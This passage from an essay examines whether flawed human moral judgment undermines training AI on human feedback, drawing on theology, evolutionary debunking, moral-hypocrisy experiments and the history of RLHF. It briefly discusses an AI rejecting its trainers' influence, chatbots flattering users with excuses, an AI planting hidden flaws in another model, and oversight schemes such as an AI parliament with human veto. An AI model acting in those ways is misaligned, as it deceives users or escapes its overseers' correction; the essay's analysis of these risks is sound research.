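The graded accounts allow a better reply to the self-defeat objection. If sin hardly affects counting and observation, people can use those abilities to detect the damage elsewhere. A man who believes he does half the housework can keep a tally for a month and learn that he does less, without relying on his sense of fairness. So the objection is strong against the claim that every human faculty is unreliable, but weak against the claim that people misjudge particular kinds of case.

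Kierkegaard has another solution, since he says that learners can discover their own error. His pseudonym Climacus also suggests that no human being could have invented the hypothesis and that it must have come from God. A reader who doesn't believe in revelation can't accept this suggestion.

The theologian William Abraham objected to Westphal on different grounds. He says that if sin has completely damaged our natural awareness of God and nothing has repaired it, it is hard to see how we could know anything important about God or ourselves. He thinks Westphal neglects grace, which on the Christian view repairs minds as well as souls. Abraham therefore has more confidence than Westphal in intuition, perception, memory and testimony, which he sees as backed by God's power and goodness.

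According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hud Hudson holds in *Fallenness and Flourishing* (2021) that sin hides from people both the trouble they are in and what their well-being consists in. They therefore need obedience, which includes humility and restraint, to cooperate with God's repair. A person could presumably refuse that repair because they don't see that anything is wrong with them. Moroney says that conversion gives people resources for thinking better but doesn't guarantee that they will.

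Abraham's point is fair against a theology that describes only the damage, but it is less useful to a developer. Even if grace has repaired some people's judgment, the developer would need to know whose, and choosing those people would itself take sound judgment.

### Evolution in place of sin

Evolutionary debunking arguments raise a similar worry without any theology. They use the origins of our moral beliefs to cast doubt on them. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) explain the idea with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by luck, but you are no longer justified in holding it.

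Joyce argued in 2006 that natural selection acted like the pill. On his account, people have moral beliefs because an inborn capacity for them fostered cooperation, and we can explain this without supposing that any of the beliefs are true. Sharon Street argued in the same year that selection shaped our values to a significant extent. She saw no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched those truths. This kind of argument seems to threaten arithmetic less, because someone who saw three lions enter a thicket and two come out had good reason to get the subtraction right.

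Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, describes Joyce and Street as arguing that our moral beliefs are systematically unjustified *if* moral truths exist independently of our minds. Street responded by rejecting that independence. On her view, moral facts are what a certain procedure would construct from people's actual attitudes.

Debunkers and theologians also explain the fault differently. Plantinga thinks that God designed our affections to work properly and that they have broken down. Joyce and Street think that natural selection favored moral judgments for reasons other than their truth. Their account has no place for the personal guilt that Kierkegaard insisted on, or for the teacher who could correct the fault.

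Vavova argues against the debunkers in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* that either we have no reason to worry about our moral beliefs, or we have one but can correct ourselves. This resembles the reply to Mavrodes. To show that selection has pushed our values *away* from the truth, a debunker needs some idea of where the truth lies, and anyone with that idea can start correcting their values. For example, someone who distrusts favoritism toward kin is already relying on the belief that strangers count.

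### How much error an aligned system could survive

Dale and Saad ask what debunking arguments would mean for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on the right values. Many technical proposals try to align AI with human preferences. Dale and Saad doubt that this is the right target, partly because of humanity's moral record, and say that doing so could just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They don't claim that debunking arguments are sound, but an argument that merely lowers our confidence in some value can still affect which values we should give a machine.

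The damage depends first on how many values the argument targets. A global argument like Street's targets all of morality, while a local one targets a particular set of values, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than animals. Dale and Saad think that global arguments are the clearest threat but arguably the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up most of one's beliefs.

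What developers should do also depends on whether people can correct the error. If they can, developers should correct the values before aligning the AI with them. If they can't, Dale and Saad suggest using other values that the argument doesn't apply to, or deploying the AI only where the suspect values are irrelevant. For example, a developer who distrusted people's judgment of their own quarrels could still train a system to divide bills.

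Our values may be slightly wrong, because we sort things into crude categories that only approximate the moral truth. An AI aligned with them would then make moral errors, but tolerable ones. Or our values may be badly wrong, in which case we should expect alignment with them to produce a moral catastrophe. Dale and Saad add that this wouldn't obviously be worse than the catastrophes people cause by acting on the same values themselves. That is not very reassuring, because the AI would act faster and on a larger scale.

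In the worst case our values are deeply, universally and irremediably mistaken. Telling the AI to follow whatever moral theory is true, without saying which, would not avoid the problem, because choosing that instruction over another is itself a value judgment and could be mistaken too. We would then be very close to the position of Kierkegaard's learner, but with nobody to supply the condition.

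Adopting a view like Street's, on which morality depends on people's attitudes, doesn't entirely remove the problem. Suppose moral truth is whatever those attitudes would settle into after reflection with full information. Someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop the belief after reflecting on its evolutionary origins, is then mistaken. Raters who give their first reaction could be mistaken in the same way.

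Dale and Saad also discuss RLHF and recognize that its key motivation is that evaluating behavior can be easier than performing it. They accept this for physical feats such as a backflip, but they think it would be foolhardy to rest a high-stakes decision on how an ordinary, untrained adult would respond to a debunking argument. On this account, these judges lack skill. Dale and Saad come closer to describing corrupted judgment elsewhere, when they suggest that developers might exclude the preferences of people whose values come from discredited beliefs about insiders and outsiders.

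They prefer to use RLHF to train an AI to seek a human overseer's approval before any high-stakes action. This avoids asking raters to settle the philosophy in advance, but the overseer still has to evaluate the proposed action. If overseers' judgment is corrupt, the method helps only to the extent that they make better decisions about a specific case with the consequences in view.

An AI that accepted the case against human judgment might also turn it on its trainers and reject good training along with bad. Dale and Saad point out that a system able to assess where values come from will know that people helped choose its own. It may conclude that they influenced it in ways that had little to do with truth. Dale and Saad compare this to people who turned against a goal that their parents, party or church had trained them toward, often because they came to believe that they knew better than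 their trainers or that the trainers had unduly influenced them.

### A parliament of AIs

Dale and Saad propose giving power to a group of AIs with different outlooks rather than to any one of them. This "parliament" can act only with a high level of agreement among its members. Dale and Saad expect that if a debunking argument persuades one member, it will fail to persuade another. Human overseers can replace or update members, and could also hold a veto.

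To illustrate, they imagine three copies of the language model GPT-4. One responds as a utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences. Another responds as a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, and the third responds according to common-sense morality. The experimenters give them fabricated evidence that the human belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected with any moral fact. The copies then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. If the killing requires a unanimous vote, the group passes the test as long as one copy votes against it.

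Unanimity offers some protection against corrupted judges. Suppose each of three members has a 70% chance of approving a harmful action and they vote independently. A majority would approve it about 78% of the time, but all three would approve it only about 34% of the time. The protection weakens if the members make the same mistakes, as they may well do if they are copies of one model trained on one set of human ratings. Telling a copy to play a deontologist may change its arguments more than its blind spots.

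The proposal also assumes that doing nothing is fairly safe. Dale and Saad acknowledge that this assumption fails in combat or on a highway, and that a large parliament might never agree. They accept a bias toward inaction because they think a wrong change to a powerful AI's values could be fatal, while people can overcome lesser mistakes later. Niebuhr might have liked the divided power but been less happy with the veto, since each member can use it to protect an existing injustice.

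### What churches have said about AI

Church statements on AI generally recognize that the people who make it have faults. *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* (2019), by a group of American evangelicals, affirms that AI will be subject to bias because humans create it, and gives continual human oversight as the remedy. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence, describes AI as a pale reflection of humanity, trained on human material. It warns against making an idol of AI and insists that humans should bear ultimate responsibility for decisions made with it.

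There are good reasons to keep people responsible. A machine can't answer for a decision, and people who hand over their choices may stop thinking about them. But someone can be responsible for a judgment without judging well. Neither statement explains how sin would affect the overseer's ability to tell a good output from a bad one, though both come from traditions with extensive teaching on sin.

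Nobody seems to have applied the noetic thesis to the claim that evaluation is easier than generation. Kuyper, Brunner and Moroney wrote about scholarship, and Westphal and Plantinga mainly about knowledge of God. Dale and Saad come closest, but they start from evolution and mostly discuss how people and machines should respond to a philosophical argument. Applying the thesis would require showing that desire distorts people's verdicts on answers someone else has written, and in which cases.

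## Psychological experiments on judging oneself and others

For decades, psychologists have compared how people judge their own conduct with how they judge the same conduct in others. Few of these experiments involve AI, but they can help a developer decide whose judgments to trust. They offer evidence on whether a stranger would be a better judge of the go-between's two answers than the go-between is, and whether a stranger with something at stake would lose that advantage.

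### Predicting who will be generous

Most people believe that they are kinder and more generous than most people. They can't all be right, but they might be overrating themselves or underrating everyone else. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, investigated which. Before a charity daffodil sale, they asked students whether they would buy a flower and how many of their peers would, and afterwards they found out how many had bought one. About 250 students took part, according to *Science behind holier than thou* (2010). Dunning (2013) gives the results, and those of similar studies, in *The paradox of knowing*.

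| | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for others | Actually did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Vote in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperate in a game that rewards betrayal | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Help pick up a spilled puzzle when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Help pick up a spilled puzzle in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

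In every experiment, people predicted others' behavior more accurately than their own. They knew that people are less likely to help when they are in a group, but didn't think this applied to them. They were also too optimistic about others, by more than 20 points in the puzzle study. Having no stake in the answer reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

The self-flattery also varies with culture, so it may not be universal. Dunning describes children at a summer school on Mallorca who predicted how many candies they would give away. Those from individualist countries such as Britain gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave about as many as they had predicted.

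These are predictions, however, and someone could accurately predict how many people will buy a daffodil but be wrong about whether people should buy one.

### Flipping a coin and keeping the better task

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues asked people to divide two tasks, one with a reward and one that was dull, between themselves and another participant. In the first experiment in *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), 16 of 20 people gave themselves the better task, but only one said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do. Most of the others didn't pretend they had acted unselfishly. They resemble Aristotle's weak-willed person more than his vicious one, and they would have been reasonable judges of someone else who did the same.

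In the next experiment, the researchers suggested flipping a coin. Ten of the 20 participants did so, and nine of those ten got the better task. With a fair coin, a result at least that favorable would occur only about 1% of the time. The samples are tiny, but Batson's later experiments produced similar rates.

People who took the better task after flipping the coin also rated their action as more moral than people who took it without flipping. Some of those who flipped had presumably won the toss fairly, so they had good reason to rate their action as moral. Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002), in *Moral hypocrisy*, tested whether these honest winners explained the higher ratings and found no support for that. They also found no support for the idea that people cheated because they weren't thinking about standards of fairness.

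People judged themselves fairly accurately when they had no excuse, but they used a poor excuse when they had one. A chatbot that tells the go-between that shy people sometimes need a push may be supplying such an excuse.

### The same unfair act, judged by the actor and by others

In a 2007 study, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno, then at Northeastern University, compared how people judged the same act depending on who did it. Participants could assign an easy task and a tedious one themselves or let a random procedure do it. According to Northeastern University (2007), about 88% gave themselves the easy task. They then judged this choice more leniently than other participants judged a stranger who made it. Participants were equally lenient toward a stranger who supposedly shared a trivial trait with them.

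That study had only 76 participants across four kinds of verdict (on oneself, someone similar, someone dissimilar and someone unknown), so each average came from about 19 people if the groups were equal. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated it online with 610 Americans. They asked participants to estimate the number of dots on a screen, randomly labeled each person an "overestimator" or "underestimator", and then offered a choice between an 8-minute picture puzzle and 20 minutes of logic problems.

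The original result did not replicate. *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that participants generally thought members of the other group had chosen as fairly as they themselves had. Only people who identified strongly with their new label favored their own side. This counts against the claim that people excuse anyone who resembles them slightly. It also counts somewhat against the claim that they excuse themselves, though paid online workers may not see much wrong with taking the shorter job.

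Valdesolo and DeSteno's 2008 study further supports the second claim and suggests how people excuse themselves. This time 93% of those who had the choice took the easy task. Some of them rated their own fairness under normal conditions, and others did so while trying to remember strings of seven digits. A separate group watched someone else take the easy task and rated that person's fairness. Under normal conditions, people rated their own choice as fairer than observers rated the other person's. But those remembering digits judged themselves as severely as they judged others, according to Northeastern University (2008).

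The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers two explanations of self-excuse in *Working to ignore our vice* (2008). People might see whatever they do as acceptable and think up reasons later, or they might first judge their own act as they would anyone's and then have to work to excuse it. The experiment with the digits supports the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the go-between's first reaction to the two answers may be better than a considered one, and a developer who gives people more time in the hope of improving their ratings could make them worse.

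More recent evidence is mixed. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, had 150 undergraduates rate how acceptable various wrongs would be if they or someone else committed them. Students in the control group rated their own wrongs about half a point more leniently than other people's. The gap almost vanished among students who had to remember a difficult string of letters and digits, but doubled to one point among those who had just finished a tiring test of attention. When the researchers put students in a bad mood, remembering the string also made the gap larger.

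These effects are suspiciously large for such brief interventions, and other psychologists have had trouble replicating the finding that a short task uses up people's self-control. The control group provides some further evidence that people judge themselves leniently. But these studies are too weak a basis for distracting raters, especially since a rater near the end of a shift may be both tired and in a bad mood.

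### Judging what one has done oneself

Comparing actors with observers doesn't show whether the actors would have judged differently as observers. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (Contreras-Huerta, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that put 61 people in both positions. Participants first chose between a smaller payment and a larger one that came with more electric shocks for a stranger. At least a week later, they rated how blameworthy it would be for someone to take the larger payment. They didn't know these were the choices they had faced themselves.

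Almost everyone (97%) showed at least some "hypocritical blame", blaming others for choices they were likely to make themselves. This figure sounds worse than it is because the researchers multiplied each person's probability of choosing the harmful option by the blame they assigned to it. Anyone who was ever tempted by that option and ever disapproved of it would score above zero.

More revealingly, people with higher scores had felt more guilt and conflict while making their own choices. If they had held themselves to a lower standard, they would have had little to feel guilty about. They were also less willing than others to squeeze a handle hard to earn money for a stranger, but about as willing to do it for themselves. At least some of these people seem to have recognized what was right but lacked the motivation to do it.

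People who wouldn't give up the money themselves could still identify the better choice when someone else had to make it, which is encouraging for anyone who trains AI on human judgments. Similarly, King David condemned the man who took the lamb in Nathan's story, although he had done a comparable wrong himself by taking Uriah's wife.

### Strangers from the other party

A judge with no personal stake in a case can still favor one side. Robertson and colleagues repeated their experiment with 606 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. This time, participants rated a choice of task as less fair when a member of the other party made it than when a member of their own party did, even though the choice had nothing to do with politics. Weak partisans did this about as much as strong ones, so a developer couldn't solve the problem by screening out strong partisans.

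Partisans can also be selective about moral principles. *The motivated use of moral principles* (Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues, 2009) reports five studies. In the first, students and other adults considered whether it is permissible to sacrifice one innocent man to save a larger group. Liberals were more likely to say that the good consequences justified the sacrifice when the man had a stereotypically White name than when he had a stereotypically Black one. Relatively conservative participants showed no such difference. In another study, conservatives were the inconsistent group, as they were more willing to accept unintended civilian deaths when the civilians were Iraqi than when they were American.

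These people were judging strangers and had nothing to gain. They had general principles available, but they could pick the principle after seeing who would suffer. A rule helps more if the judge has to commit to it beforehand. When Uhlmann and colleagues showed liberals both versions of the sacrifice one after the other, the liberals' answer to the first version again depended on the man's name, but their answer to the second matched their first. Showing raters the same case with the parties swapped might therefore make them more consistent, though it might also commit them to whichever answer they gave first.

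Partisans can keep their principles and still reach the judgment they want by changing what they compare an event to. APS summarizes work by Daniel Effron and colleagues on how people excuse or condemn things by imagining what might have happened otherwise. As Effron and colleagues point out, "Facts require observation; counterfactuals just require imagination." After the 2020 election, for example, many Republicans believed that the pandemic would have gone much better under Donald Trump, and many Democrats believed that it would have gone much worse without Joe Biden.

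### The bias blind spot

People who know that their judgment is biased can decline to judge. But in *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) found that people notice bias much more readily in others than in themselves. They described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, including the tendency to let self-interest influence one's view of the greater good. On a nine-point scale, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. Stanford students may have grounds for thinking that they reason better than the average American, but 30 students in another class also thought they were less biased than their classmates, and 76 travelers at San Francisco's airport thought they were less biased than the other travelers.

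Telling people about the bias didn't help much. Pronin and colleagues asked 91 students to rate themselves on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The researchers then explained that most people do this and asked the students how they would score on an objective measure. Only 19 of the 79 said they would score lower than they had rated themselves. The other 60 said their ratings were accurate or too modest. If half of the 91 really were above average, at least 14 of those 60 were wrong, though many of the others could have been right.

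This finding has held up better than most. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated these parts of the research in Hong Kong and the United States. Across 969 people, the blind spot was about one standard deviation, a large effect for psychology, and roughly 80% of participants denied their own bias after reading about it. In one secondary result, the larger samples showed modest self-flattery about faults that people notice in themselves, such as procrastination, where Pronin and colleagues had found none.

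Pronin and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to rating chatbot answers, because people had to evaluate the source of praise or criticism they had just received. Twenty pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence. The researchers randomly gave one student in each pair a high score and the other a low score, then asked both how valid the test was. In 15 pairs the high scorer thought it was more valid, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. In those pairs, high scorers gave it an average rating of 4.53 out of 7 and low scorers 2.13, but this overstates the difference because it leaves out the five pairs in which the bias didn't appear. The students also thought the score had influenced their partner's opinion more than their own.

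This experiment was small, and Chandrashekar and colleagues did not repeat it. But the scores were meaningless, so nobody had a good reason to rate the test higher or lower based on their score. A go-between who reads that an apology is due has received something like a low score, and may conclude that the chatbot gives bad advice.

### How much a disinterested judge helps

A disinterested stranger seems to be a better judge than the person who acted. The evidence is strongest for predictions, because researchers could check them against what people did. It is weaker for moral verdicts, because several small studies found that people excuse themselves but the largest study mostly did not. The stranger's advantage probably remains when the judge has a trivial connection to the person judged, such as a shared label, but it shrinks when they belong to rival parties or when the verdict affects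 how the judge looks.

This supports reading Westphal's law as a claim that judgment suffers when a subject matters to the person judging. Some people can judge an ethical question well even when others can't, though Brunner's rings might suggest that everyone judges ethics badly. A developer can therefore get better verdicts on the go-between's quarrel by asking someone else. Impartial raters are harder to find for abortion or immigration, where almost everyone available has a side. The developer also can't rely on raters to say when they are biased, so it would be better to ask what stake they have, or to ask their peers about them.

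### Inconsistency and moral truth

Most of these experiments measure whether people are consistent or favor themselves, not how far their judgments are from the moral truth. One way to measure hypocrisy is by the difference between how people judge their own act and how they judge the same act by someone else (Jones, 2011). If someone calls an act fair when they do it and unfair when a stranger does it, at least one verdict is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. They may be too easy on themselves or too hard on the stranger. The people who judged both acts equally while remembering digits may have been equally wrong about both.

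When people judge themselves and others differently, it is sometimes hard to say, even in principle, which judgment to correct. In *People make the same Bayesian judgment they criticize in others*, participants condemned someone for using statistics about social groups to judge two individuals who had behaved identically. They shared less money with this person and even paid to punish them, but then made the same judgment themselves. Whether someone defends the condemnation or the judgment will depend on whether they care more about treating people equally or guessing accurately.

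Such comparisons also cannot detect an error that all the participants share. If a psychologist had asked the Germans Caesar described to rate a raid across the border, they might have excused it equally in themselves, their friends and strangers, and so shown no hypocrisy. In the daffodil study, students were too optimistic even about their peers, but the researchers could detect this shared error only because they could find out how many flowers people had bought. Nobody can check in the same way whether the go-between owes an apology.

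## How AI alignment came to rely on evaluation being easier, 2017 to 2024

The researchers who first trained modern AI systems on human verdicts could often check those verdicts, because they began with video games and simulated robots. Until then, programmers usually had to write a formula for the objective of any system that learned by trial and error. A game's score can serve as that formula. But as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, it isn't clear how to write one for scrambling an egg using a robot's sensor readings. A robot trained on a rough approximation often scores well without doing what people wanted. People could demonstrate the task instead, but not if the robot's body is very different from theirs. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people "can only recognize the desired behavior".

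### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In one of their experiments, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. A person watched two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. These choices trained a reward model, as in RLHF today, and the person kept comparing clips of the robot's latest attempts. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

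The researchers judged these clips themselves and had no formula for a good backflip to check their choices against. The lack of a formula hardly matters here, because anyone can see whether a robot has landed upright, and few people have a reason to believe it did when it didn't.

For other tasks, the researchers hired contractors and hid the real score from the system so that they could later check the results against it. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on about 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the real score. The Atari games went less well. In *Q\*bert*, the system never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips confused the raters. In the racing game *Enduro*, the contractors tended to reward progress toward passing another car even when the car didn't get past, and this helped the system learn. A consistent bias in human judgment can therefore be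 useful when it happens to favor behavior that leads to the goal.

Christiano and colleagues also modeled raters' mistakes, assuming that a rater has a 10% chance of answering at random. Half of those random answers would be right by luck, so a rater comparing a perfect flip with a fall would choose the fall about 5% of the time. This is a sensible model of contractors who click too fast, but not of a rater who likes falls. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later warned that human raters make regular, predictable errors.

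The method was cheap. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost roughly $36 at the American minimum wage, and the computing cost $25. But people had to keep making comparisons throughout training. A system that learned *Pong* only from comparisons made at the start sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to try to score them, which led to very long rallies.

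### Two assumptions and an exclusion

A year later, Leike and colleagues turned this technique into a plan for aligning AI in general and stated its assumptions. The first was that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". They found this plausible because most people can work out what others want, and because machine learning systems had already learned concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They also assumed that for "many tasks we want to solve", "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the ...".

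By "easier" they meant less work or ingenuity, or something like the measures of difficulty in the theory of computation, but not greater accuracy.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. It concedes that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, because checking a "yes" may require working out the answer oneself. It suggests asking for an explanation as well, since checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one.

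Whether the go-between owes an apology is a yes-or-no question. An explanation probably helps someone who wants to know the answer, but it may just give an excuse to someone who wants the answer to be no.

Leike and colleagues explicitly set aside what they called the "preference payload", which covers whose preferences a system should follow, how to weigh different people's preferences against each other, and when the system should disobey. They thought these questions were obviously important but separate from the technical problem of getting one system to do what one user intends, and they intended their approach to work whatever the user's ethics.

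The argument from corrupted judgment enters at this exclusion. If an aligned system is one that acts as its user intends, and the go-between intends to be excused, then a chatbot that writes good excuses is perfectly aligned. Calvin might object that the go-between's intentions are the problem. Leike and colleagues could fairly answer that they had never claimed to fix those. (The prophet Nathan would also have been out of scope, since King David hadn't asked for his opinion.)

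However, a developer can't put all of the problem of corrupted judgment out of scope by declining to take sides in ethics. Suppose the go-between sincerely wants honest advice, then reads the two answers and picks the flattering one. The choice misrepresents the go-between's intention, and a reward model that learns from it will get that intention wrong. The whole plan rests on the assumption that a system can learn what users intend, and in this case that assumption fails.

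The plan also called for people to judge difficult work with help from AI systems they had already trained on simpler tasks. Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes would grow from one level to the next, and suggested that using several systems at once might reduce them. As with Condorcet's judges, this works only for mistakes the systems don't share.

### P, NP and a wrong map

Leike and colleagues supported the evaluation assumption with an analogy from computer science. They took it from a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues for debate, a method in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Suppose a traveler has a map and wants a round trip that visits every town exactly once. With known methods, the time needed to find such a trip can grow exponentially with the number of towns. To check a proposed trip, the traveler only has to follow it on the map and tick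 off the towns.

Roughly, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. In the analogy, the AI proposes the trip and the person checks it.

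Nobody has proved whether P equals NP, but in October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Under the hypothesis, every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) time, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the exponent in the new algorithm's running time is roughly *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which grows a little more slowly than *n*.

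In practice this hardly narrows the gap between solving and checking. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method for solving such problems. The refutation also gives researchers nothing new for many other hard problems, including finding the shortest route for a traveling salesman.

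Even a proof about P and NP would concern only how much computation a problem takes. The analogy takes for granted the map and the definition of a round trip that the traveler uses to check a trip. If the map shows a bridge that doesn't exist, the traveler will quickly approve a trip across it every time. A corrupted judge is like a traveler with a wrong map. A proof that P equals NP would not make the go-between any better or worse at recognizing when an apology is due.

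### Leike's defense of December 2022

By the end of 2022, a much bigger plan depended on the assumption that evaluation is easier. OpenAI wanted to build AI that would do alignment research and have people judge the results. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) called the greater ease of evaluation "a very general principle" and defended it with examples from five areas. For each of Leike's reasons, the table lists anything that could show that a judge was wrong.

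| Area | Why Leike thinks judging is easier | What could show that a judge was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal problems | Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ | A mechanical check |
| Sports and games | Spectators who couldn't play well can tell who is ahead | The final score |
| Consumer products | Comparing phones is much easier than building a better one | Measurements of battery life, but nothing comparable for how nice a phone is to hold |
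| Jobs | Companies can't afford to spend as long judging work as employees spend doing it | Profits, though they rarely reveal much about one employee |
| Academic research | Reviewers spend hours on papers that took months | Errors that come to light later, if anyone looks |

Even biased supporters of opposing teams can settle a dispute about the score by reading the scoreboard. They will probably still disagree about whether a tackle was a foul, and the go-between's quarrel is much more like that disagreement.

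Leike mentions that low-quality nutritional supplements often flood the market because buyers can't tell what is in a pill without expensive laboratory equipment. These buyers lack information, but they don't want to be deceived.

According to the argument about jobs, a company that couldn't tell good employees from bad ones would lose out to companies that could. Competition probably eliminates some bad judgment, but only where it harms the person judging. The Germans Caesar described, for example, saw no disgrace in robbing their neighbors, and presumably got richer as a result.

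### Agreement among reviewers

Peer review is a better comparison for moral judgment, because reviewers also have no objective score to check their decisions against. Leike estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours and that four reviewers can judge it in about 12. Yet two committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time about papers for the most prominent slots. Leike considers this agreement incredibly high and notes that OpenAI's own raters agreed with each other only about 70 to 80% of the time.

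These figures come from an experiment at the 2021 conference, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* They sent a tenth of the papers to two separate committees without telling the committees. The committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers and agreed on the other 77%. But conferences reject most papers, so two committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have agreed about 65% of the time. The 77% also includes 118 papers that were counted as agreements although their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half.

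The 94% agreement is even less impressive. For the prominent slots, one set of committees chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, with only three papers in common. Committees choosing the same numbers of papers at random would also have agreed about 94% of the time, because both would have passed over nearly every paper.

In fairness to Leike, many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues treated near misses as agreement, the disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16%. The reviewers were clearly responding to something in the papers.

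Agreement between judges doesn't show whether they were responding to quality. Suppose two equally accurate judges choose between two answers and err independently. They will agree 77% of the time whether each is right about 87% of the time or about 13% of the time, because bad judges can agree on the wrong answer as often as good judges agree on the right one. Judges who share a bias may agree even more often.

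Citations provide a rough outside check on reviewers' scores. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited a similar experiment they had run at NeurIPS in 2014 and compared reviewers' scores with the papers' later citations. They found no correlation for accepted papers but did find one for rejected papers that came out elsewhere, so reviewers seem better at spotting weak work than at ranking good work. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) gives the correlations as 0.05 for accepted papers and 0.22 for rejected ones, and attributes the lower figure partly to the narrow range of scores among accepted papers. Citations aren't fully independent of reviewers' judgments, however, since the people who cite papers probably share many tastes with the people who review them.

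Reviewers in 2021 could also flag papers for ethical concerns, which was the part of the experiment closest to moral judgment. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to uncertainty about what to flag, and the pattern looks more like random error than a shared bias. Authors, who had the most at stake, showed a clearer bias. The median author gave a paper about a 70% chance of acceptance, when the conference accepted about 26%.

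Leike ends the discussion of peer review by saying that the principle seems true at least for writing "a paper that gets into NeurIPS". The reviewers can't be wrong about that task, because their approval is the goal. In the same sense, the go-between can't be wrong about which answer pleases them.

Judging a paper may still take less work than writing one, but the difference is also surely smaller now than 1,000 hours to 12. Fortnow observes in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that AI has made it easier to prove theorems and write papers, which leaves university departments with more papers to judge and less idea of what each author contributed. A group of theorists has advised departments to consider at most three recent works per candidate and to test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them.

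### The exceptions that Leike admits

Leike acknowledges that evaluation is sometimes harder than generation. You can sign your name more easily than anyone can tell whether a squiggle is your signature. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell from the encrypted data alone that the picture shows a dog.

Deliberate deception is a more serious exception. Leike notes that an AI could plant a hidden flaw in another model just by controlling the randomness in its training, and that a reviewer who didn't know this trick would miss it. Reviewers may also be unable to run suspicious code to see what it does, in which case rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

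In all these examples the judge lacks information, such as a key or knowledge of a trick. Leike doesn't consider corrupted judges.

Leike argues that if people couldn't evaluate alignment research, then a person who solved the problem without any AI could not convince anyone else, and human research would be hopeless too. This is a fair reply to critics who distrust only AI-written research. But someone who believes that human judgment is corrupt can accept that human research is hopeless too, at least on questions about what AI systems ought to value.

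### Wentworth's objection and asking again

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI researcher John Wentworth (2022) objected that the analogy with P and NP rests on a biased sample, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. So the analogy supports only the claim that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy.

Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. Some computer programs finish and others run forever. It is easy to write one that finishes, such as a program that prints "hello" and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether any given program will finish, as Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* recounts. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that ran the procedure on the program's own code and then did the opposite of what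 the procedure predicted.

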